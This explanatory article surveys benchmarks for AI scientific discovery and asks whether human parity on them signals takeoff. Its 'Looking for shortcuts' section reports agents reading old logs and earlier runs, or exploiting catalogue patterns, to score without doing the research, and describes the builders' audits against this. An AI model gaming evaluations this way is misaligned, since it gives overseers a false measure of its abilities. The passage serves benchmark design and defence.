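# Benchmarks for AI scientific discovery, and whether human parity on them signals takeoff

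## What is being measured and what it is supposed to predict

A discovery benchmark is a standard set of tasks, scored by fixed rules, in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system must find out something that nobody has told it. The answer may be new to everyone, such as a faster algorithm, or the test's makers may know it and withhold it, as when they pose the question behind an unpublished paper. AI companies, governments and forecasters follow the scores because if AI systems can do research as well as people, they can do research on AI, and many forecasts of very rapid progress start from that point. People therefore use the scores both to measure what a system can do now and to predict what will happen next, but a test that measures current ability well may be a poor predictor.

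### Benchmarks, agents and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that different systems, including models released a year apart, can be compared on the same test. *When AI builds itself*, a report by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a typical benchmark called SWE-bench. A model receives a real open-source codebase and a real bug report, and must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests, so the change can be scored without anyone reading it. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once models score close to the maximum, because it no longer distinguishes strong systems from stronger ones.

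A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that works in steps with tools. It runs code or orders an experiment, reads the result, and picks the next step. Researchers call the software that connects the model to its tools a scaffold, and the same model can do better or worse depending on the scaffold.

The human baseline is the score that people, or published human work, achieve on the same tasks. Human parity means an AI score equal to a stated baseline under stated limits of time, tools and cost. In one Anthropic test, for example, the solver must speed up a small AI model's training code, and Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. An AI system that achieves the same speedup has matched the researcher in one sense, but the significance of the result depends on how long the system ran and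 what the run cost, so the definition of parity should include those limits.

An exam question comes with the problem already framed and a mark scheme already written. In a discovery task, the solver has to choose what to investigate, gather the evidence and decide when there is enough to stop. Anthropic illustrates this range with the work its staff do at different stages of their careers. A new employee is told that the export button is broken and fixes it, which is similar to answering an exam question. A more experienced employee has to find out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

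Most tests of AI research ability give the agent only part of a researcher's job. In RE-Bench, an agent works on seven machine-learning engineering problems and a program scores the results. The agent must find a method, but someone else has chosen the question and defined success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that this setup leaves out much of what researchers do. An agent can raise a score by trying small changes and keeping the ones that help, but it cannot use that procedure to choose which hypotheses are worth testing, decide what would count as an answer, or recognise that an approach has failed and start again.

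### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea that machines might take over the design of machines is older than any of these tests. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the statistician I. J. Good wrote that once a machine was good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" would clearly occur, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines.

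The version usually quoted now comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Some writers date it to 1964, with some reason. In a note reprinted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, Good wrote that the text grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963 and reached its final form in May 1964. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

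The philosopher David Chalmers later filled in the steps in *The Singularity* (2010). In Chalmers's reconstruction, a machine more intelligent than people is also better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. Since people designed the first machine, that machine can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same holds for each successor. Chalmers made an exception for "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others, such as a disaster, a lack of inclination, or deliberate prevention. Chalmers also allowed centuries for the first human-level AI, whereas Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

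This argument assumes that one can measure intelligence and compare it between systems, which Chalmers accepted for simplicity while noting that others might reject it. Nobody has such a measure, and benchmark scores are the practical substitute. Good also began from a machine far above human ability, which is a much higher bar than parity. The argument that begins at parity owes more to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, whose 1985 article Chalmers summarises. If human-level AI designs computer processors, and faster processors make the AI work faster, each design cycle takes less time than the last. Solomonoff also considered a rapid increase in the number of artificial researchers. On this account, machines no more intelligent than a good scientist could set off an acceleration through their speed and numbers.

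### The modern terms

Recursive self-improvement is the current name for the mechanism in which AI systems improve the process that builds their successors, which then improve it further. Writers disagree about when the term applies. The *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026 ties it to full automation, with no need for human intervention. Wen's survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), instead requires gains that strengthen a system's capacity to produce further gains, and does not count repeated optimisation by itself. A laboratory could meet either criterion without the other. Its improvements might compound while many people are still involved, or shrink with each round after it has removed everyone from the process.

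Takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does much of the research behind it. The word covers very different speeds. Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it happens within minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it takes months or years.

A software intelligence explosion is a takeoff that comes from better algorithms alone, while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish this software feedback loop from two others, one that works through better chip technology and one that works through producing more chips. The software loop gets most of the attention because it needs no new factories.

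Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Takeoff does not guarantee transformative AI. Anthropic considers full recursive self-improvement plausible, but points out that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or move up an election date set by a constitution.

In December 2026, AI systems do a large share of the work of building AI. Agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, according to AISI. In some projects they also propose and test ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent 11 weeks examining the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks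 about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with some 80% of the current acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Agents working alone look weaker. In August, Kirgis and colleagues reported that agents given six days to answer an open research question did all the engineering but made little headway on the question, though the models in that trial were not the newest even then.

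### Four links from a score to takeoff

Salvaggio's sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes a recent example of inferring takeoff from parity. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AIs would match the best human AI researchers in a couple of months. He expected this to lead, by 2030 or earlier, to AI that at least equals the best human experts in every field. Such a forecast, when based on benchmark scores, depends on four assumptions.

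1. From score to ability: a system that matches people on the benchmark can do the research that the benchmark stands for. This fails if the tasks leave out the hard parts of research, or if the system had already seen the answers.

2. From ability to research speed: a laboratory that uses such systems makes progress faster. This fails if the work that AI cannot do sets the pace, as human review of code has begun to do at Anthropic.

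3. From research speed to a self-reinforcing loop: faster research produces AI that is itself better at research. This fails if the gains land elsewhere, for example on tasks that a program can check, which in Salvaggio's view need not bring the other skills that self-improvement requires.

4. From loop to takeoff: the improvements compound quickly enough, and for long enough, to make progress speed up sharply. This fails if each new improvement is so much harder to find than the last that the extra research effort only keeps progress steady.

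Thorstad presses the last of these objections hardest, and the mathematics of the loop decides how much force it has. The chain as a whole is weaker than any part of it. If each link had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all four would hold about 41% of the time. (The 80% is only for illustration.)

Takeoff could also happen without this chain, so a low score does not rule it out. Anthropic argues that progress could compound even if Claude never acquires good judgement about which problems to work on, because each researcher would direct far more work than before. If that is right, research could accelerate while agents still score below people on every test of independent discovery.

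There is disagreement about how much any evidence will settle. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together researchers from AI companies, officials, academics and forecasters to discuss the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that the participants with strong views fell into two groups, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and the other expecting slower progress that levels off early. They disagreed because they had different views of how research works. In one view, AI at first makes researchers perhaps 20% more productive, then ten, a hundred and a thousand times as productive as AI takes over more of the work. In a "fizzle", automation spreads just as widely, but the added research yields too little to keep capabilities rising. Others expected a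 few hard-to-automate tasks to limit overall progress, or expected people to keep discovering new kinds of work that progress requires and AI cannot yet do.

Each group could also reconcile its view with evidence against it. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those who expected slow progress could see a sign of limited general intelligence, and those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools. When AI took over more research tasks, the sceptics could reply that these tasks were unusually easy to specify and grade. That reply applies especially to benchmarks, because their makers need tasks that are easy to specify and grade. Toner and colleagues divided AI research work into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, conducting experiments, ideas, and strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels.

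### Why the field of research matters

A headline that AI has matched human scientists means different things in different fields. The four links describe the case where those scientists are AI researchers. The system can then work on training methods, data and code for its own successor, and if that work succeeds, the successor is a better researcher.

If AI matches human chemists or biologists, its successes will be things like catalysts and drugs. These can improve AI only indirectly, through better chip materials, cheaper energy, or profits that pay for more computers, all of which are limited by the speed of factories and markets. Mathematics is more closely connected to AI, since a new algorithm can run on existing chips at once, but most theorems have no bearing on how anyone trains a model. Parity in these fields would be evidence for transformative AI well before it was evidence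 for takeoff.

The connection also runs from AI research to the rest of science. Anthropic expects a system that can automate AI research to have skills that carry over to other fields and begin to change them. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop thought this self-evident. Others thought that AI companies can easily collect data on their own research but would need costly data-gathering before their systems succeeded at anything else.

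Toner and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to two unknowns. One is sample efficiency, or how little data a system needs to learn a new task. The other is how far a field depends on serial experimentation, in which even the best experts must wait for the result of one trial before designing the next. Simulation and automated laboratories can shorten that wait in some fields, but nobody yet knows how many. Where the wait stays long, AI research could be highly automated inside a few companies for some time before the effects reached anyone outside. Toner and colleagues think this lag could give governments time to respond.

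## How discovery tasks are built

The builder of a discovery task must have an answer that the solver cannot look up. This is hard when the solver is a language model, because companies train these models on much of the published scientific literature. Researchers call a test contaminated if the answer, or work that reveals it, was in the model's training data or available to it during the test. Open mathematical problems avoid this problem because nobody has the answer, but nobody knows in advance how hard they are. Builders who want a standard set of tasks therefore usually withhold a known answer. They can invent the laws of an artificial world, release real laboratory measurements only as the solver spends its budget on them, block access to a published source, or train a model only on text from before the discovery.

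### Invented worlds

*An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes a test built at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The test has five virtual worlds, loosely modelled on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each world has about five rules that differ from those on Earth, so a model has to experiment and will go wrong if it relies on what it knows about real chemistry.

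The solver is an agent system called Albert, in which the same language model takes several roles. An Explorer makes baseline observations with the world's three to six instruments. A Theorist then proposes competing hypotheses and experiments to test them, a Director picks an experiment, and a Technician runs it. The cycle repeats until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours pass.

Other language models then compare the submitted theory with the true rules and vote on how many it contains, and people check many of the results. Each model gets three runs in each world and only the best one counts, so the score is closer to the model's best performance than to what a user should expect from a single attempt. Only fully correct rules count, and there is no penalty for false ones, so a model that finds three rules and makes up two more scores the same as one that submits only the three.

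GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two of the chemistry rules. Neither found more than three of the five in ecology, physics or genetics, where there were some rules that no model found. Even so, Rowstron and Chadha saw a large rise in scores over about six months of model releases.

Invented worlds give the best protection from contamination, because no paper contains their rules. ARIA also keeps the rules secret so that they do not end up in the training data of later models. Experiments need almost no resources, since each one is only a call to a program. But the method sacrifices realism. The instruments are simulated, most of the worlds respond the same way every time, and everything that matters is observable, which is rarely true in a laboratory. Rowstron and Chadha also worry that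 worlds written with the help of language models may suit language models.

In a second ARIA test, the agent mixes 40 compounds to make the best material it can. Each experiment returns noisy readings of four properties, and every experiment after the first 15 lowers the score. Agents that could write their own analysis code, or keep notes on strategy from earlier runs, did little better than agents that only used the instruments. With code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but it ran about 159 experiments, compared with 35 for GPT-5.4. Which of the two does better overall depends on the penalty for each extra experiment, which the simulator's builder chooses.

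### Real measurements on a budget

*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) keeps the budget but replaces the invented world with published laboratory work. It has six "campaigns", two each in biology, chemistry and materials science. A program stands in for the laboratory and releases only the measurements that the agent orders. In five campaigns, it replays values that the original researchers recorded. The sixth, on propylene, uses a digital twin, a model that the original researchers trained on their experiments, so its "measurements" are predictions, mostly for alloys that nobody has made.

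In the propylene campaign, for example, the aim is to find a copper alloy that helps an electric current turn carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. Each candidate is copper with one or two of 14 other metals added in steps of 1% of the atoms, up to 5% in total. That allows 980 alloys, 70 with one added metal and 910 with two. The agent can order 736 of them, and the other 244 are held out for the final test.

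The agent starts with seed data on 120 catalysts: 15 pure metals and the 105 alloys that combine two of them in equal parts. These data are a poor guide to alloys that are nearly all copper. Indium has no effect in an equal mixture with copper but is the best single addition in small amounts, while tin shows the opposite pattern.

The agent then orders a batch of 20 alloys. The laboratory program returns the share of the current that went into each chemical product, and the agent uses the results to choose the next 20. After three rounds it has tested 60 alloys, about 8% of the pool. The program rejects repeat orders and batches of the wrong size, and it records every order in a log that the agent cannot edit.

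To pass the campaign, the agent must pass two tests, which Wen and Liu call gates. The discovery gate counts the good alloys among the 60 that the agent measured. An alloy is good if it yields a propylene current above 2.0 milliamperes per square centimetre, and 14 of the 736 in the pool do. An agent choosing at random would find about 1.1 on average (60 × 14/736). To pass the gate, the agent must find at least 7, half of the good alloys, which fewer than one random selection in 20,000 would do. Choosing by a textbook ranking of the added metals finds about 2, and the search procedure from the original study finds about 5, so both also fall short.

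The learning gate tests whether the agent has understood the pattern well enough to predict alloys it never measured. At the end of the campaign the agent hands in a small program that gives any alloy a score. The grader uses those scores to rank the 244 held-out alloys, then compares the ranking with the true values using a measure called normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG):

NDCG@k = (1/Z) × Σ max(yᵢ − τ, 0) / log₂(i + 1), summed over positions i = 1 to k

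Here yᵢ is the true value of the alloy that the agent's program ranked in position i, and τ is a baseline set slightly below the performance of pure copper. An alloy earns credit for the amount by which it beats the baseline, or nothing if it does not. The logarithm reduces the credit for lower positions, so an alloy in first place gets full credit, one in second place gets 63% and one in third place gets half. Z is the total that a perfect ranking would earn, so the best possible score is 1.

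Suppose, with invented numbers, that three alloys improve on the baseline by 3, 1 and 0. Ranking them in the correct order gives 3 + 0.63 + 0 = 3.63. The reverse order gives 0 + 0.63 + 1.5 = 2.13, so its score is 2.13/3.63, or 0.59. In the propylene campaign, only the top 20 positions count, and the agent needs a score of at least 0.52.

In 19 of the 30 attempts, agents passed the discovery gate but failed the learning gate. They passed both in 6. GPT-6 Astra found eight or nine good alloys every time, enough for a perfect score on a benchmark that counted only discoveries, but only one of its three prediction programs ranked the unseen alloys well enough to pass.

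The opposite failure occurred in a campaign to improve an enzyme. Sonnet 5.5 ranked unseen variants better than every model except GPT-6 Astra, and one of its attempts found 195 good variants, more than the required 190. That attempt still failed because the variants were largely near-copies. They belonged to 142 distinct families, and the gate requires 175.

The pilot tested ten combinations of model and agent software, each of which attempted every campaign three times, for a total of 180 trials. Of these, 51 passed both gates. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate at 72%, followed by Opus 5.5 at 67%, a difference of one trial in 18. The next best rate was 44%. Agents failed 25 of 30 attempts at the hardest campaign, a search for magnetic alloys with two separate regions of good compositions. Every trial completed all its rounds and delivered a working prediction program, so the failures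 came from the choice of experiments and the quality of the predictions.

Wen and Liu estimate that an expert would need 8 to 12 hours for each campaign, while GPT-6 Astra averaged about half an hour. Their estimate doesn't cover how often an expert would pass. The only reference solution is a program that Wen and Liu wrote themselves.

Replay keeps the noise and irregularity of real materials, and once somebody has done the laboratory work it is cheap, with model fees of about $560 for the whole pilot. But an agent can order only what is in the catalogue, so it cannot invent a new kind of experiment or question the goal. Builders also need large published datasets, and publication exposes the answers. Wen and Liu accept that a model may have memorised some of the data. To address this, they plan to connect to a working laboratory that would produce unpublished results. They have defined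 the interface but not yet run it.

### Published findings with the source blocked

A builder can also take a finding from the literature, give the agent the question and the data, and block access to the paper. Autonomous Science Bench lets its agents search the public web but, as an extra defence, uses a network filter to block the known sources of the answers. A filter can miss a copy of the paper, and it has no effect on what a model learned in training.

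In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead restate landmark discoveries as puzzles, without the field's technical terms, and ask the model to solve them. This takes few resources and needs no laboratory data, but it works only if the model doesn't recognise the discovery.

*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) took the most labor to build. It contains 60 research projects in 11 fields, from astronomy to robotics, selected from more than 1,300 candidate ideas. More than 40 experts spent over 31,000 hours on the benchmark, or more than 500 hours per project, and much of that time was spent reviewing and revising the tasks. In the main trials, the agents had no external tools.

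To find out how much of an agent's success comes from the instructions, Zhou and colleagues wrote each project in four versions, with the same data, goal and scoring but different amounts of help. In one project, the agent sees a pattern changing on a surface and must predict how it will look later. The fully guided version provides the type of equation behind the pattern, the numerical method and the formulas for each step. The second version provides only the kind of equation to expect and the families of methods that suit it. The third provides only the data and the goal. The fourth adds distractions, including wrong guesses about the physics and chatter about sport and semiconductor markets.

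| What the agent receives | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Full method, with equations and steps | 50.91 |
| The method, without the steps | 29.10 |
| The goal and data only | 26.62 |
| The goal and data, with distractions | 26.99 |

These are averages over 18 combinations of model and agent software. Removing the detailed steps lowered the average by almost 22 points, and removing the method as well lowered it by only 2.5 more. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents have less trouble choosing a method than turning it into a working procedure. Consistent with this, agents used 59% more text when given the method without the steps than when given full guidance, and also more than when given no method. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a named method commits agents to one direction but leaves them to reconstruct the details.

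The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the procedure. In the pattern example, full guidance also reveals the form of the equation, which is part of what a scientist would have to discover. Some of the 22 points may therefore come from removing part of the answer. The second drop may also be small because agents that had already failed could not score much lower.

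The strongest system, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, behaved differently from the average. It scored 71.78 with full guidance, 49.57 with the method alone and 51.60 with neither method nor steps. Repeated runs varied too much to separate the last two scores, so naming the method gave no measurable help. It was the only system to score above 50 when choosing its own approach. The trials did not include GPT-6 Astra, the best model in Wen and Liu's pilot, so they do not show the most that agents can do at the end of 2026. But the gap between versions is a reason for caution about any benchmark that supplies a procedure, because agents can score far higher on it than they would with only a question and some data.

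### Models that know only the past

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a test for artificial general intelligence. The test is to train a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. It has become known as the Einstein Test, which is also the name used in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). It is more realistic than the other designs because its target is a discovery that changed physics. In principle, it also eliminates contamination, because the training text predates the answer.

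*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a current model to pretend it is in an earlier year, such as 1911, does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially where that knowledge bears on a question only indirectly. Excluding it requires training a new model from scratch on old text, which several groups have now done.

The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it did not develop the idea, and most attempts failed. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about a person in an elevator that led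 Einstein towards general relativity. That hint supplies part of the discovery, so even a success would have been somewhat weaker evidence that the model could make the discovery itself.

Keeping later knowledge out of a model is difficult. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text published before 1931. They filtered out documents with anachronisms, but knowledge of the United Nations and the post-war division of Germany still got into the model. Such leaks come from misdated documents and from old books with modern introductions or footnotes. Hla had a similar problem. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the stricter version exists because the standard one was trained on some text from after 1900.

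Builders can check for leaks by asking a model about events after its training cutoff. A correct answer means that later text has leaked into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) runs this check with 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. The historical models mostly passed, but the paper does not treat this as proof that their training data is clean, because a model may have seen a later fact and be unable to recall it. A quiz on well-known events could also easily miss a few stray pages of later physics, which would matter more for a test of relativity than any number of facts about presidents.

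Models trained on old text are also weaker. Scanning software garbles print, and Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on the same texts typed out by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer scanning software makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues also trained a model of the same design on web text, using the same amount of computing. It did better on standard tests than their model trained on old text, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed only about half the gap.

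These models are therefore too weak to settle Hassabis's question. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect enough old text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far behind current systems. Such a model might fail to find relativity because of its size and its damaged training text, and if it succeeded, someone would have to show that no later text had leaked into its training data.

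Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that more computing would not help. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction draws out what follows from given premises, induction finds a general rule in many examples, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Zahavy argues that Einstein had too few observations for induction and could not have deduced his premises, because deduction starts from premises. That leaves abduction, which Zahavy says language models have no mechanism for, although they could plausibly derive the rest of the theory from Einstein's assumptions.

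An experiment that 张 describes gives this some support. In July 2026 Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave an AI model of orbital motion several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something from them, but it produced a different wrong law of gravity for each system. ARIA's results point the other way, since GPT-5.5 stated all five rules of an invented chemistry that it could not have read about. But ARIA's agent could run experiments for up to 24 hours, and Zahavy's argument is about discoveries made when data is scarce. Neither result shows what a strong model would do with only the evidence available in 1911.

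### Looking for shortcuts

Even when the answer is well hidden, an agent may find a way to score without doing the research. During ARIA's first runs, old logs and shared folders were visible, and some agents tried to read about previous attempts instead of running their own experiments. Rowstron and Chadha do not regard this as cheating, since old logs are useful evidence to anyone who wants the answer. But the runs were no longer independent, because one model could benefit from another's discoveries. ARIA now isolates each run. When agents are allowed to keep notes on strategy, a filter removes exact settings so that the notes cannot reveal answers.

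Wen and Liu look for shortcuts by submitting entries that should fail. An agent that does nothing must score 0. They also enter predictors that buy no measurements and rank the held-out designs from the seed data or a rule of thumb. If one of these passes the learning gate, agents could pass it without experimenting. Entries that buy measurements but ignore the results must fail on at least 90% of the alternative ways of dividing or ordering the data. Wen and Liu also require their own reference solution to pass.

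The checks exposed several weaknesses. In the campaign on a protein that detects lead in water, the original researchers had used a computer model to choose the variants for their later rounds. Ranking those variants by their number of changes gave an NDCG of 0.73 without any measurements, so Wen and Liu dropped the later rounds. In the enzyme campaign, they withheld the name of each variant's batch because the share of good variants ranged from 0.5% to 76% across batches. In the magnetic alloy campaign, choosing the 64 compositions nearest to an equal mix of cobalt and nickel found 39 of the 60 best, so they changed the scoring to require an agent to find good compositions in both regions.

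One remaining weakness is that agents can find good variants without using experimental results. In the lead sensor campaign, successful attempts averaged 70% good variants in their first batch, before the laboratory program had returned any results, compared with about 9% for random choice. The agents may have noticed which combinations appear most often in the catalogue, a pattern that the reference solution also uses. One entry that relies on this pattern and ignores its measurements still finds enough good variants to pass the discovery gate. Memory of the published study could also produce such a first batch. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations, because its test predictors are simple rules and fitted models that were not trained on the paper's text. The learning gate offers some protection, since the entry that ignores its measurements usually fails it.

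Careful checks take a lot of expert time, and builders have to repeat them as agents find new shortcuts. *AutoSciBench* (2026), from the biotechnology company Genentech and the Korean university KAIST, automates the process. A program generates tasks, lets agents attempt them, and uses records of the attempts to find and close shortcuts. Agents scored 22.4 percentage points lower on the resulting computational biology tasks than on human-assembled benchmarks, and 25.5 points lower in materials science. The new tasks also received higher average quality ratings in all three fields studied. The ratings are better evidence than the lower scores that the tasks remained sound, because revising tasks in response to agents' attempts tends to make them harder for those agents even if it does not make the tasks better.

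## How open-ended research is graded

Most research questions have no answer key, so graders need another standard. *Closing the Empirical Loop*, which reports three cognitive science studies by AI agents, notes that no objective test of a manuscript's quality exists and relies on structured expert review. Other researchers measure improvement on a numerical target, have a language model apply a rubric, submit papers to peer review, or ask scientists who have already worked on the same question to judge the work. The choice of grading method can change the result. In 2026 two groups built research agents on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. One group's human reviewers rated its papers about equal to human conference papers, while the other group's reviewers rejected both papers they read.

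### Improvement on a numerical target

A numerical target works when everyone agrees whether higher or lower is better. Google researchers had an AI system write programs that forecast COVID-19 hospitalisations in the United States. The standard forecast there, the CovidHub Ensemble, combines the predictions of many teams. In a retrospective comparison, 14 of the system's models beat the ensemble, according to Google Research's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered empirical software*. But the system did not have to choose the target. A referee whose report Nature (2026) published asked the developers of a system of this kind to make clear that it writes software for scientific work and does not do the scientific reasoning itself.

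*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses numerical targets to grade AI research. It describes a Google system of the same name that starts from a paper accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and tries to beat its results. The system lists the weaknesses of the accepted paper's method, proposes new ideas and tests them on a small part of the benchmark. It drops the clear failures, tunes the promising ideas and runs the survivors on the full benchmark. Later rounds build on the results of earlier ones. Once the system has a winner, it removes or changes parts of the method to see which ones help, then writes a paper. On a sample of 33 problems, a run took two to three days and cost $3,765 on average.

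ScientistTwo beat the human state of the art on 86 of 107 problems. The average relative gain on those 86 was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so some very large gains pull up the average. Neither figure includes the other 21 problems. Relative gains are also hard to compare across problems. Cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% is a 50% gain, but the same improvement measured as accuracy, from 98% to 99%, is a gain of about 1%.

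Selection may also inflate the gains. ScientistTwo tries many ideas and picks the best by its results on the full benchmark, so the winning score may be partly due to luck. The example Nam and colleagues describe in most detail, a time-series forecasting method, lowered the average squared error on seven datasets by about 2.5%. They report that it also worked on other datasets, which is better evidence of a real improvement than the benchmark score alone.

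In another test, on how to split text into units for a language model, Nam and colleagues twice gave ScientistTwo its own winning method as the new starting point. The successive gains were 10.9%, 9.6% and 8.2%, so the system could build on its own work, at least on this one problem.

### Rubrics and model judges

Many findings cannot be expressed as a single number. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain. A language model that grades another system's work, called a model judge, can apply the rubric to thousands of answers cheaply.

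*HeurekaBench* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) takes its grading criteria from published studies. The researchers started with 22 recent papers from *Nature* and *Cell* on single-cell biology, which measures gene activity in individual cells. A language model extracted ten candidate findings from each paper, and a second model assembled code to reproduce them. People then ran the code and kept a finding only if the output matched the paper. This left 41 of roughly 220 findings, from 13 papers, which the researchers turned into 50 open-ended and 50 multiple-choice questions. They removed questions that language models could answer from memory.

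An open-ended question might be how cytokines, a type of signalling molecule, change in ageing muscle. The agent receives the data and writes an answer. GPT-4o then splits this answer and the published one into separate facts and scores the agent's answer from 1 to 5. A score of 5 requires every published fact and no contradictions. The best agent averaged 2.58.

To check the GPT-4o judge, Panigrahi and colleagues asked 11 researchers with experience of single-cell data to grade 25 of the answers. The judge's grade was within one point of the experts' median on 24 of them. This is a loose standard on a five-point scale, especially as most of this agent's answers scored near the bottom. The rank correlation of 0.90 is stronger evidence, because it means the judge and the experts put the answers in nearly the same order. But the experts also graded each answer against the published finding,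 so their agreement shows that GPT-4o applies the answer key much as a biologist would. It does not show whether the key contains everything worth finding in the data.

Human parity on benchmarks for AI scientific discovery probably does not signal takeoff. Under the HeurekaBench rubric, an additional finding neither raises nor lowers the agent's score as long as it does not contradict the published answer. An agent that misses the published result but discovers something equally important gets a low mark. If the published result is wrong, an agent that finds the right answer loses marks for contradicting it.

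Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthInsightBench*, try to avoid this by grading the evidence for whatever the agent claims. They also start from 40 published studies in ten fields, but mainly to confirm that each dataset contains something to discover. They re-derived two main results from each dataset and checked how the results held up under changes to the sample, method and measurements. The agent sees only the data and a neutral goal, and the judge applies the same 29 criteria to every claim in the agent's report.

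A claim can earn 100 points: 45 for a traceable chain of evidence, 15 for robustness, 15 for controls that rule out other explanations, 10 for holding up on independent data, 10 for novelty and 5 for naming a test that could overturn it. The score for a task is then:

Score = 0.6 × S₁ + 0.2 × S₂ + B(yield) + B(target) − P(false)

S₁ and S₂ are the points for the agent's two best claims. B(yield) is a bonus of up to 10 points for the number of reasonably supported claims, and B(target) is a bonus of up to 10 for matching the original study's findings. P(false) is a penalty of up to 10 for claims that the agent's own results or a re-analysis clearly contradict. An agent that missed both published findings could therefore still score 90.

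Yang and colleagues tested four agent programs on the same underlying model. Their average scores ranged from 58.4 to 60.3, too close to distinguish them. All four earned about 80% of the points for traceable evidence but only 11% to 16% of the points for controls. In one chemistry task, for example, the data contain sharp spikes that look like a new physical effect. An agent has to compare several ways of interpolating between the data points to tell whether the spikes are real, and the agents seldom ran such checks.

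A general rubric can still undervalue a valid finding. Some tasks supply only one dataset, with no suitable data to hold out for confirmation, so even a sound claim loses the points for independent data. A surprising observation without follow-up tests will also score below a dull one with good controls, even though it may matter more to the field. Another weakness is that Yang and colleagues used a single judge, a compressed version of GLM-5.1 with reasoning turned off, and have not yet done their planned comparison with human experts. The agents ran once per task on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also without reasoning, so the low marks for controls may not apply to the strongest models.

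### Peer review by people and by models

Peer review needs no rubric written for each task, and human scientists have to pass it too. The best-known attempt to pass peer review with AI-written papers used The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners that proposes ideas, runs experiments on a computer and writes papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes submitting three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*, the reviewers knew that 3 of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

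One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as they had agreed in advance. *Nature* published the team's account of the system in March 2026. People sometimes confuse this with *Nature* accepting a paper that the system wrote.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. They had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, so one success in three submissions overstates how often the system produces an acceptable paper. Kirgis and colleagues point out that any developer can generate many papers cheaply and report only the acceptances.

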